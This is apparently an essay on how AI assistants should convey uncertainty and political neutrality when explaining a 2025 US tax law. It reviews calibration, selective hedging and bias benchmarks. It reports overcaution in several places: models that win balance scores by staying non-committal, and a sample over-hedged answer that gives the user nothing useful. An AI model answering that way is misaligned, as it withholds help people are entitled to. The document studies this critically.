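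Language models can easily favor a claim just because it is repeated. When Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from a single social media user, the models switched to the user's version. They did much the same when the two identical tables came from different users. But when both users were named above a single table, the models stayed with the agency's version. The repeated text seems to have influenced the models more than the number of people behind it. Telling them to ignore repetition helped but did not solve the problem. The models were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first, so the best current models may do better.

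The safest approach is to trace each figure to the organisation that first calculated it and count that organisation once. Otherwise, twenty search results about the CBO's June 2025 letter could outweigh the single August letter that describes the final act.

### What it means for an assistant to be calibrated

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the statements that it makes with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should turn out to be true. For every level of confidence *c*:

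share of statements that are correct, among those made with confidence c = c

Suppose an assistant makes 100 statements about users' taxes and benefits, and its developer later checks them:

| Stated confidence | Statements | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The assistant is overconfident when it says 90 per cent and too cautious when it says 50 per cent. Researchers calculate the expected calibration error by averaging the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, weighting each by its share of the statements: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

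An assistant needs more than a low calibration error to be useful. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a model can reduce that error to zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. An assistant could similarly use Gale and colleagues' overall estimate for 2026 to tell every filer, "There's an 85 per cent chance that your taxes fall." If the estimate is right, this answer is perfectly calibrated, but the server learns nothing specific to her own case. A good assistant also has to give high chances to people whose taxes will fall and low chances to everyone else.

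### Why no one can check the net effect

A developer can fill in a table like this for tax and benefit amounts. Users learn what they owe when they file their taxes, and whether they still get SNAP when the state reviews their case. The developer can compare the assistant's answer about what someone would have owed in tax without the act with a calculator's result.

The "Correct" column would stay empty for the act's net effect on a household, because nobody sees how the same household would have fared without the act.

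Developers can test forecasts about groups instead, but the results are few and slow to arrive. An assistant whose forecasts are right 70 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, so ten results can't reliably distinguish it from one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Congress rarely passes enough large tax laws in a decade to provide even ten results. Economists were still arguing about the wage effects of the 2017 tax law eight years later.

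An assistant that is well calibrated on taxes therefore has no comparable track record on wages. If it estimates the probability that the bartender is better off overall, it should say that the figure depends on which analysts it trusts.

### Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

Models vary a lot in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

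Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, scoring 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Someone who guessed at random and reported 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mainly because it often gave wrong answers with high confidence. A free service might use a small, cheap model like this.

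Some of the questions had answers that no model could look up or work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave their answers a 25 per cent chance of being right, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options. That is encouraging for questions about the server's future wages, but those questions don't come with a list of options that makes the odds of a guess easy to calculate. The test also had no questions about taxes or benefits, and the models tested are older than today's best.

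Other research gives more reasons not to take a stated percentage at face value:

- According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.
- *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence can change with the wording of the request, though less so in larger models.
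- *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains good information about whether its answer is correct, but that its stated confidence hardly reflects it. By adjusting that activity, the researchers brought the two closer together.

A developer without access to a model's internal activity can run the same household through it several times. If the tax cut comes out as $2,225 in four runs and $1,340 in the fifth, the model probably missed the tip deduction in that run. Five identical answers are weaker evidence that the answer is right, since a model that has learned the wrong rule will repeat its mistake.

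### What models do when their sources conflict

Models often pick a side without mentioning that the sources conflict. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had three smaller models write reports on 100 topics from web pages that contradicted each other. A little over half of the models' claims were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. Asking the models to be cautious and hedge lowered this share by less than two percentage points. More detailed instructions made one model worse.

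This measure works poorly for estimates of a law's effects. If a model writes "the CBO expects a loss and the White House expects a gain", the scoring can split the sentence in two and mark both halves as one-sided, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An answer that names who expects what is usually better for the server than a vague one that no source contradicts.

Liu and colleagues got better results by pointing out the specific conflicts to a model and asking it to answer again. This raised the accuracy of four models by one to four percentage points on a test of common misconceptions. The method occasionally backfired. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several pages contradicted it.

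*EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) proposes a method that converts disagreement between sources into a measure of uncertainty instead of hiding it. An assistant needs such a method for a dispute about wages. But many estimates of the 2025 act differ only in baseline, year or scope, and an assistant that treated those differences as uncertainty would sound unsure about figures that don't conflict.

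### Manski's case against false certainty

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that policy analysts claim to know more than they do. In *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013) he calls this "incredible certitude". One of his main examples is the CBO, which gives Congress a single figure for a bill's ten-year effect on the deficit, even when the bill changes a large part of the economy. Congress and the press then treat the figure as settled because everyone has agreed to use it. When rival analysts each publish an exact figure based on different assumptions, readers face what Manski calls "dueling certitudes" and cannot tell how much either side knows.

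Analysts can reach more precise conclusions by making stronger assumptions, but stronger assumptions are harder to believe. Manski wants analysts to start with what the data show under weak assumptions, even if that yields only a wide range, and then show how each added assumption narrows it. In *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, libertylensecon criticizes the official estimates of the 2025 act on similar grounds and asks for tests of how much the results depend on the assumptions.

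Manski's argument also applies to the weighted average. The weights are assumptions too, and in the invented example they moved the chance of a gain from 50 to 88 per cent. If an assistant can't defend its weights, "70 per cent" is also false certainty. It would be more honest to say the estimates run from a loss of $200 to a gain of $900, and that two of the three analysts expect a gain.

The usual objection is that people need an answer and a range doesn't give them one. Manski himself retells a possibly invented story in which President Lyndon Johnson tells an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The objection has some force. If an assistant told the bartender that the act's effect on him lies somewhere between a loss of $4,000 and a gain of $6,000, he would learn nothing new. An assistant could also use wide ranges to avoid saying anything that supporters or opponents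 of the law might dislike.

But a range is often enough to answer the question that matters to the user. If every credible estimate is positive, she is better off, and the analysts disagree only about how much. When the range includes both gains and losses, the assistant can still give the bartender a firm figure for his tax cut.

People can also make good decisions without an exact probability. For example, the couple in their early sixties could lose $2,400 a year in SNAP if they don't document their work hours. Suppose collecting the paperwork takes an afternoon, which they value at $60. The effort is worthwhile if it lowers their chance of losing the benefit by more than 2.5 percentage points, because 2.5 per cent of $2,400 is $60. An assistant may not know whether the paperwork lowers that chance by 10 points or 50, but it can advise them to collect it either way.

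## When does a caveat read as taking a side?

An assistant can get every figure right, weigh the forecasts sensibly, and still tilt an answer through its caveats. Suppose the server receives one of these two replies:

> In theory, the act could pay you up to $1,400 more through the child credit, but only if you earn enough and your family has the required Social Security numbers. It takes away your food stamps if you don't document 80 hours of work a month, unless your children are young enough to exempt you.

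> The act pays you up to $1,400 more through the child credit, as long as you earn enough and your family has the required Social Security numbers. In theory, it could take away your food stamps, but only if you don't document 80 hours of work a month and your children are too old to exempt you.

Both replies give the same amount and the same conditions, so a fact-checker would pass both. But the gain sounds doubtful and the loss settled in one reply, while the other does the opposite. "In theory" and "but only if" are hedges, which are words, caveats or counterpoints that weaken a claim or mark it as uncertain. The gain and the loss both follow from written rules, so neither deserves more doubt than the other. Selective hedging means attaching more doubt to claims that suit one political side than to equally well supported claims that suit the other. The server is unlikely to notice it because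 she sees only one reply.

### How hedges come to favour a side

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, list 38 techniques that can slant an answer while it still looks objective, several of which involve caveats. They consider it especially telling when a writer hedges inconvenient facts heavily and states convenient ones flatly.

Language models hedge unevenly. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write texts for and against positions on 14 topics, such as support for environmental policies. A language model then rated how much each text hedged, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every model hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it. The gap averaged 0.43 points, ranging from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Aya Expanse, and was in the same direction in all 16 languages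 tested. This doesn't prove selective hedging, since the case against may sometimes have had weaker evidence behind it.

Order and emphasis can make an answer seem to take a side, just as a hedge can. "You gain $1,400, but you could lose your food stamps" sounds worse than "You could lose your food stamps, but you gain $1,400", because readers tend to take whatever follows "but" as the point. An assistant has to choose some order, and if it always leads with what matters most to the user, it at least has a reason unrelated to political party.

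An assistant can also tilt an answer by questioning only one source's motives or labelling only one source's politics. In an experiment in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people rated their trust in a dissenting scientist at 3.96 on average if the scientist had a vested interest and 4.95 if not. Participants who were better at scientific reasoning reacted more strongly. The experiment was about scientists, but readers may well react similarly to learning of a think tank's interests.

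Vague wording favours a side when the assistant has a number and doesn't use it. Gale and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the poorest fifth are worse off in 2026. "Some low-income households may lose out" is true, but it would also be true if one household in a hundred lost. If the same answer gives the average tax cut to the dollar, the losses seem more speculative than the gains.

Finally, an assistant can hedge a claim that needs no hedge. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one of them. Writers often do this because they want to be fair. Giving both sides works for opinions, but the truth about a checkable fact need not lie in the middle. Every independent analysis found that the act increases the deficit, so an assistant would create false balance by writing "analysts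 disagree about whether the act reduces the deficit".

Models don't always resort to false balance under pressure. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models answered users who sounded sceptical of science, and none conceded more to the sceptics. With those users, a Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus, while a Mistral model hardly changed. That is reassuring about accuracy, but a retiree who wrongly believes that the act abolished tax on Social Security needs to hear about the $6,000 deduction rather than a more forceful correction.

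### A test with matched left and right questions

Phan and Kim work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. In May 2026 they and their colleagues published a way to measure slant that no single answer reveals. They matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked each model how good, how bad, how right and how wrong each subject was, wording each question five ways, which gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

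In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and Islam, and it listed ten kinds of harm under Christianity. It declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, gave a shorter list of criticisms, and blamed most of the problems on extremist movements, governments or patriarchal interpretations instead of on the religion.

Phan and colleagues score the answers in two ways:

- Sentiment Consistency measures symmetry of rhetoric. A grader reads both answers in a pair together and decides whether the difference in framing shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
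- Helpfulness Consistency measures substance. A grader reads each answer separately and decides whether it is helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful.

Each score is an average, expressed as a percentage, and higher is better.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
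| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Several of these models now have successors, but up to then newer versions had not reliably done better than older ones. Grok 4.3 did much worse than Grok 4.1 Fast, and GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5 on both measures. Scores also depended heavily on wording. Claude Opus 4.7 got 90 per cent for helpfulness when the request began "Argue that" and 39 per cent when it began "Tell me how".

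The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is a little misleading, because the score is an average and not a comparison between the sides. A model that is fully helpful about left-coded subjects and half as helpful about right-coded ones would score 75 per cent, the same as a model that is 75 per cent helpful about both, and only the other measure could show the difference.

### Why training on one measure fails

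A model can score well on symmetry by being equally cautious about everything. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had the best Sentiment Consistency of any commercial model tested, at 48.6 per cent, and the worst Helpfulness Consistency, at 24.4 per cent. An assistant that told every user "it depends on many factors" would treat supporters and opponents of the act identically without helping either.

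A model can score well on helpfulness by arguing whichever side the user asks about. For example, it could list harms for someone who asks how the act hurts them and benefits for someone who asks how it helps them. Each answer is useful to its reader but may be slanted.

Instructing a model to be even-handed doesn't solve this on its own. The instructions Anthropic gives Claude on its website include a request for even-handedness. When Phan and colleagues added the same text to their tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, while Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent. The average of the two barely changed, and the model became more balanced mostly by giving partial answers.

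Their training method rewards both qualities. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. About 500 prompts train the model to give substantive answers about specific positions and people on either side. About 500 more are open requests, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each open request, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The grader then rated where the trained model's answer fell between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint.

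For the open requests, the reward is:

reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness

| Type of answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but non-committal | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Useless | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

Because the points are multiplied, perfect balance can't make up for a useless answer. The model earns three times as many points for a substantive, balanced answer as for a non-committal one.

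The trained model also did well on requests it had not trained on. Its score on a test of paired political requests that Anthropic designed rose from 82 to 98 per cent. When it had to choose between policies, its preferences moved toward the centre, though they stayed closer to those of Democratic politicians than to those of Republican ones.

### How far to trust the graders

A language model produced every score in that study, and no people checked whether the answers read as slanted. Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with four different graders. The trained model came first with all four, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single grader. But the trained model's Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2 to 61.5 per cent depending on the grader, and the order of the other models changed. GPT-5.5 had the best average of the six leading models when it graded the answers itself, and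 came fourth with each of the other three graders. The gaps between those six models were often only a point or two, too small to show which company's model is fairest.

All four graders also used the same list of manipulation techniques that had guided the training, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what is on the list. The training defines balance as the midpoint between two answers that Gemini wrote. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if Gemini's right-wing answer was more extreme than its left-wing one, the midpoint was off-centre.

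Other research gives a mixed picture of automated graders. With a carefully prepared grader, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports good agreement with experts on whether a text is neutral: an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. The score for which way a text leans was 0.79. Agreement was weaker elsewhere:

- In Amayuelas and colleagues' study, one grader rated 85.9 per cent of the pairs even-handed and another rated 97.2 per cent of the same pairs even-handed. A third, Cohere's Command A, rated its own texts 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two did.
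- In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), pairs of graders agreed in only 61 to 72 per cent of cases on whether an answer was for, against or neutral.
- In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average of three graders had a correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings of political lean, based on 100 answers.

Agreement among graders doesn't show that they are right. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three graders agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did, yet their scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average. The humans disagreed so much about some qualities that their average was an unreliable standard.

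The greatest risk for questions like the server's is that graders may mark down answers that express honest doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases that express uncertainty to a stronger model's answers. The grader preferred that model 58.6 per cent of the time without the phrases and 22.8 per cent with them, although the content was the same. That grader was an old Llama model, and newer ones may do better. But Phan and colleagues' training reward also deliberately penalises hedging. That makes sense for "Argue that capitalism is good", but it could do harm if it trained a model to tell the server flatly that she will keep Medicaid.

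### What readers make of uncertainty

A hedge makes an answer favor one side only if it changes what readers believe, and some hedges change it much more than others. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared numerical ranges with verbal hedges in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

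On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a sentence saying the figure was uncertain. Across four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal statements lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure.

An assistant could give each side one caveat and still favour one of them, so counting caveats would not reveal the bias. If it wrote "$2,000 to $2,400" for a possible loss of benefits and "this is uncertain" for a tax gain, readers would probably doubt the gain more.

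The pattern held for a politically contested number. When a news story reported that 101,000 more people had come to Britain from the EU than had left, adding the sentence about uncertainty lowered trust from 3.90 to 3.28, while adding a range from 68,000 to 132,000 did not change it significantly. People who disliked immigration trusted the figure less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw a real story about unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the rate of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure less.

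When van der Bles and colleagues put "estimated" or "around" before a number, readers considered it no more uncertain than the number alone. An assistant that relies on the word "estimated" will therefore probably fail to warn the bartender that a wage forecast is doubtful.

These experiments used figures about the present, while most questions about a law concern the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number slightly at most and did not affect trust in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges had a similarly small effect on trust in projections of future deaths.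 Vague statements that uncertainty existed could lower trust in both the number and its source.

Readers differ in how they react to ranges. In the studies that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. People may also prefer narrow ranges to wide ones, according to another review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. An assistant therefore has reason to look for better information, but it should not make a range narrower than the evidence supports.

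**Disagreement bothers people more than imprecision.** Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students pairs of expert forecasts of sea-level rise. In one version, one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40. In another, both predicted between 10 and 40 inches. The midpoint and the extremes were the same, but the students rated the conflicting exact forecasts least favourably. A second study found that people treated overlapping ranges much like agreement and separate ranges much like conflict.

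When an assistant compares two organisations' exact figures, it may make their disagreement look larger than it is. If the organisations published overlapping ranges, the assistant should show those ranges. But it shouldn't hide a real disagreement by merging the forecasts into one range. The White House and Penn Wharton disagree about whether wages will rise or fall, and the assistant should tell the bartender that.

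### Sounding neutral

An answer full of hedges often sounds neutral, and there is evidence that people like this. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. People saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least.

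The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance. Raters found the new answers less biased and better, and said they were more likely to use a model that answered this way. The new answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance".

That works for a question such as whether to keep the death penalty, where people who agree on the facts still disagree about values. But it could backfire on the server's question. A model trained to seem neutral might learn to call her SNAP rules "complex" when she needs to know whether her children exempt her. Harrison reports Hall's own warning that what readers see as neutral can differ from what is correct, and that some facts may need to outweigh readers' perceptions.

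Some readers also dislike balance they consider false. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people to rate AI answers on 20 disputes about values. On average, approval was less than 10 per cent lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side, but the average loss was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that the issue didn't have two sides.

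### Equal evidence, equal hedge

An assistant could avoid selective hedging by hedging equally strong evidence equally, whichever side it helps. Hedging both sides equally regardless of the evidence would mislead when one side's claims are weaker. If an assistant expressed as much doubt about the text of the tip deduction as about the White House's wage forecast, it would make the deduction seem too doubtful and the forecast too reliable.

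But the rule doesn't ask for that. It asks for equal hedges only when the evidence is equal, so a weak claim should get more doubt than a strong one. Both sides in the argument over the 2025 act have some of each:

| Claim | Whom it suits | Evidence | Fitting caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tip deduction saves the bartender $885 in 2026 | Supporters | Tax rules and facts he supplied | His job must be on the IRS list |
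| The act will raise the average worker's pay by at least $3,945 | Supporters | One forecast, far above the others | A similar forecast in 2017 was probably several times too high |
| People who must document 80 hours of work and don't will lose SNAP | Opponents | The programme's rules | Some parents and others are exempt |
| The act took SNAP away from 4 million people | Opponents | Enrolment fell by about that many | Some may have left for other reasons |

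Under this rule, a fair assistant may hedge one side more often overall. Suppose it adds a serious caveat to 10 per cent of well supported claims and 90 per cent of weak ones, regardless of party. If 60 per cent of the claims about gains are weak, and 30 per cent of the claims about losses are, then:

gains: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 90% = 58%

losses: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%

The gap is 24 percentage points even though the assistant has treated equal evidence equally, so the hedging gap that Amayuelas and colleagues found is hard to interpret. Phan and colleagues' pairs have the same problem. One pair is veganism and the carnivore diet, which are political counterparts of a sort, but researchers have studied vegan diets far more, so a good answer might need different caveats for each.

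The harder objection is that the rule depends on a judgment of how strong the evidence is, and that judgment can be biased even when the rule is followed perfectly. A model biased against the White House will rate the White House's evidence as weak. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the aims developers train into models are not neutral, because they overlap with left-leaning values. This argument is weak for the size of a tax credit, which doesn't depend on anyone's values, but stronger for the choice of what to warn about. For example, a model trained to prevent harm may be quicker to mention lost health insurance than a missed pay rise.

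An assistant can limit this problem by setting its standards for caveats before it sees which party they help, as it does when weighting forecasts. A wage forecast from a Democratic president's economists should get the same caveat if it has the same method and the same poor record.

### An over-hedged answer, rewritten

The bartender with a six-year-old daughter might get this reply when he asks whether the act helps him:

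> The One Big Beautiful Bill is complex, and its effects vary from person to person. You may save some tax, possibly through the new deduction for tips, but this depends on many factors and some provisions are temporary. Experts disagree about the law's wider economic effects. The law could also affect your health coverage. You may want to consult a tax professional.

Every sentence is true, and no one could accuse it of favouring a party. But he could have guessed most of it. The rewritten answer keeps only the caveats that could change the result by an amount he would care about, or that settle a dispute he has probably heard of:

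> You're probably about $2,200 better off in tax in 2026 than you would have been without the law. About $900 of that depends on your job being on the IRS's list of tipped jobs, and everyone loses that part after 2028 unless Congress extends it. I've assumed that you and your daughter both have Social Security numbers valid for work. If she has one and you don't, the law costs you about $360 instead. If you have subsidised private insurance and the new rules end your subsidy, the cost of replacing it comes out of your gain. At $6,000 a year, you'd end up about $3,800 behind. I haven't counted any effect on your wages. Two outside forecasts range from a loss of about $150 a year to a gain of about $75 in the long run. The White House expects a raise of at least $3,945 for the average worker, but its similar forecast in 2017 was probably several times too high.

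The answer replaces "some provisions are temporary" with an amount and a date, and "experts disagree" with three forecasts. It leaves out the uncertainty about his exact earnings, which hardly affects his gain. It shows how much he would lose without his subsidy, but not how likely he is to lose it, because the assistant doesn't yet know what insurance he has.

The experiments on uncertainty support using numbers here, though they tested ranges in short texts and news stories, not a list of conditions from a chatbot. Such a list can also grow too long. If the bartender wants a shorter answer, the assistant should keep the caveat about insurance, because that condition could leave him thousands of dollars worse off.

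Most of these caveats lower his estimated gain, which could look like a slant against the act. They lower it because he already gets as much from the tip deduction as he can, so a mistake about his tips can only make the estimate too high. If the assistant told the server that she could lose $2,400 in SNAP, most of the caveats would make the act look better, since an exemption or a few documented hours of work would reduce her loss.

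## What counts as a politically neutral answer, and how is it measured?

Hedging equally when the evidence is equally strong is one possible standard of neutrality. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have published others, and both companies test their models for political bias. Most of these rules and tests suit a question such as "Should the rich pay more tax?" better than the server's question, which has an answer that depends on her pay and her children's ages.

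### What the AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits a model from ever steering users toward its own agenda. OpenAI counts selective emphasis, hiding relevant facts and refusing to discuss controversial topics as steering, so selective hedging would probably break this rule too.

By default, a model should also be objective. On a factual question, it should rely on evidence and emphasise the best-supported position. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually describe the main views without taking a stance. When a topic has several perspectives, it should make the strongest case for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

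These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, and neither description mentions a change to the rules on objectivity. The 18 August 2026 update clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. That matters when, for example, a retiree wrongly assumes that the act has abolished tax on Social Security and asks how much he will save.

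Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists similar ideals. Claude should be accurate on every topic, avoid unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". It should be able to describe each side's views in words that side would accept. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) adds that Claude should treat different viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, a principle from the "constitution" that sets out Claude's values.

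Anthropic also trains Claude on short descriptions of its character. According to one, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Claude can do this on abortion by keeping its opinion to itself, but it is harder when the facts suit one party. An assistant may sound liberal if it reports the $1,200 loss the CBO estimates for the poorest tenth, or conservative if it reports the bartender's $2,225 gain, but it shouldn't leave out either figure.

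According to another description, Claude should present objective data instead of pushing people to challenge their perspectives, which isn't its place. With the retiree, that means correcting the factual error without challenging his opinion of the president.

Developers who build products on these models can override the defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic also lets developers configure Claude to reflect their own views, within its usage policy. A campaign group could therefore take a model with a high neutrality score and build a chatbot that tells the server only what she would lose under the law.

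### What the US government asks for

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires models to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and to be nonpartisan. It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

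Stray and colleagues describe the AI companies' work on neutrality tests as a reaction to the order. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had been reporting political bias results since February 2025.

The order doesn't apply to the chatbot on the server's phone, but it would apply if the IRS bought an assistant to answer taxpayers' questions. The administration that championed the 2025 act would then help decide whether answers about the act were neutral. The White House has called the CBO left-leaning, so it might object to an assistant that starts from the CBO's figures. A Democratic administration would have the same conflict of interest over its own laws.

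The rule on partisan judgements also applies only to what developers do on purpose, so it doesn't cover slant caused by outdated training data.

### Is a disputed estimate a fact or a controversy?

"How much is the child credit in 2026?" is a factual question, and "Is it fair to make people work for food aid?" is a moral one. "Will the act raise my pay?" is harder to classify. It has a true answer, but nobody knows it, and the two parties give different answers.

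OpenAI's document includes a sample answer to a similar question, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" One paragraph describes the public services the money could pay for and the case for fairness. The next gives opponents' view that higher taxes could discourage investment and slow growth. Fairness is a matter of values, but the claim about investment is a prediction that economists can study. The sample answer doesn't indicate how large the effect might be.

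That may be good enough for a general question. In the same format, the bartender would get something like "Supporters say the act will raise your pay, while critics doubt it." He would not learn that two outside forecasts of the long-run effect range from a loss of $150 a year to a gain of $75.

OpenAI's rule about dividing attention leaves a similar gap, because how widely a view is accepted may not match how strong the evidence for it is. If half of voters believe the White House's wage forecast, an answer based on acceptance alone would give the forecast half of the space, even though the evidence justifies much less. The conflict mostly disappears if "acceptance" means acceptance among people who study the question, but OpenAI doesn't say whose acceptance counts.

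Anthropic's rule raises the question of how much disagreement it takes to end a consensus. Every independent analysis found that the act increases deficits, while the White House promised a reduction. If one official dissent is enough, any government can turn an inconvenient finding into a controversy by publishing its own number. If only independent analysts count, someone has to decide who is independent, and Republican leaders would object to including the CBO. Counting only independent analysts is still better if the assistant uses the same test for both parties. For example, the assistant could count only analysts who publish their methods and don't work for the politicians who passed the law.

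An assistant can avoid much of the problem by splitting a disputed estimate into parts:

| Statement | Kind of claim | Neutral treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The White House forecasts a raise of at least $3,945 for the average worker | A fact about who said what | State it without a hedge |
| That forecast is probably several times too high | A judgement of the evidence | Give the reason, and judge other forecasts by the same standard |
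| Higher pay for most workers would justify cuts to SNAP | A value judgement | Leave it to the user |

Most of the difficulty is in the middle row. If an assistant skipped it to avoid controversy, the bartender would have to guess which forecast to believe.

### Anthropic's test: matched requests from left and right

Anthropic measures neutrality by giving a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican health care policies. The test covers 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence, which makes 1,350 pairs. Another language model then grades the answers on three measures:

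- **Even-handedness:** whether the two answers are similarly helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Even-handedness is the main score. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's policy and a few bullet points for the other's would score low.

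| Model | Reported | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 98.3% |
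| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

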